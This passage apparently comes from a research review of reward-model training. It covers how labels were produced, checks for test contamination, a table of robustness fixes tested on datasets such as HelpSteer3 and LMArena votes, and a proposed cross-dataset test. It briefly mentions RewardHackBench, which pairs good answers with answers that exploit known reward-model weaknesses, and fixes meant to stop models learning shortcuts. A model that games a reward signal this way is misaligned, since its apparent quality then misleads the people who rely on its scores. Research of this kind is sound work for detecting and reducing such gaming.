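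The labels changed much more than the texts. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, and language models and reward models guided by those checks handled the rest. The language models that did the labelling average 86.0 on the seven tests when combined into a single judge, and the 8-billion-parameter reward model averages 85.8. The reward model appears to have learned much of these larger models' judgment, which would explain how old prompts and answers could produce such a large gain.

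The team's selection of pairs may also have helped on the benchmarks. Annotators started with questions that had objective answers and little controversy, and discarded pairs when they could not tell which answer was better. They applied written criteria for each pair instead of their own tastes. Benchmark pairs also tend to have a clear winner, the team noticed, and it suspects this is why clear training preferences help so much. If so, the gain may be smaller on questions where reasonable people disagree. The team also acknowledges that its procedure may miss minority preferences.

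Copied test questions are a less likely explanation. The team removed training pairs that shared a 13-word sequence with a test prompt. It later searched prompts and answers for shared sequences of five to 13 words, had a language model review the matches, and found no real contamination. Such searches can miss completely reworded test questions.

The results are strong evidence that reward models can learn more from public preference data than earlier ones did. They are weaker evidence about how well the same method would work on newly collected data, because most of the prompts and answers come from existing datasets.

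### What independently collected data would add

An independent dataset would have its own prompts, answers and judges. PRISM and Community Alignment come closest. Both also record who made each judgment, so researchers could check whether a repair helps some groups and harms others.

HelpSteer3 has new human labels, although it continues an existing series from the same company. Recent LMArena votes cover new prompts and answers from newer language models, but the voters are still visitors to the same website.

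The table lists the results for robustness repairs on these four sources, including some from earlier sections.

| Dataset | How researchers used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | *DynaCF* trained on it and gave less weight to pairs that encouraged shortcuts | RM-Bench accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.1% |
| LMArena votes | Movva and colleagues swapped 1,000 training labels on refusals | Safety accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% |
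| LMArena votes | The Skywork team tested variants of its Gemma model | Accuracy was 62.4% and 52.3%, compared with 63.6% for the original |
| LMArena votes | The Skywork team tested its newly curated data | Accuracy rose from 62.2% to 77.3% |
| PRISM | No test of RRM, Crome, the paraphrase penalty or the counterfactual pairs | – |
| Community Alignment | No test of RRM, Crome, the paraphrase penalty or the counterfactual pairs | – |

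*DynaCF* shows that a repair can work when the training data come from outside the most heavily reused datasets, although its test shares prompts with RewardBench. The LMArena results are mixed. The Skywork team's new data raised accuracy in predicting LMArena votes by 15 points, but the team's training pool draws on public preference data and so may contain earlier LMArena votes.

Two test sets from 2026, *RMGAP* and RewardHackBench, add new pairs, but neither records a broad sample of people's own choices. The way *RMGAP* was constructed determines which answer suits each prompt, and RewardHackBench pairs good answers with ones that display a known exploit.

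A fairer test would train an ordinary and a repaired reward model on UltraFeedback, compare them on PRISM, and then repeat the experiment with the two datasets swapped. A gain in both directions would be hard to attribute to the quirks of either dataset. A gain in only one direction would be harder to interpret, because the two datasets' judges may apply different standards. For example, a repair that teaches a reward model to favour refusing harmful requests should raise accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF and may well lower it on LMArena votes, even if it works as intended.
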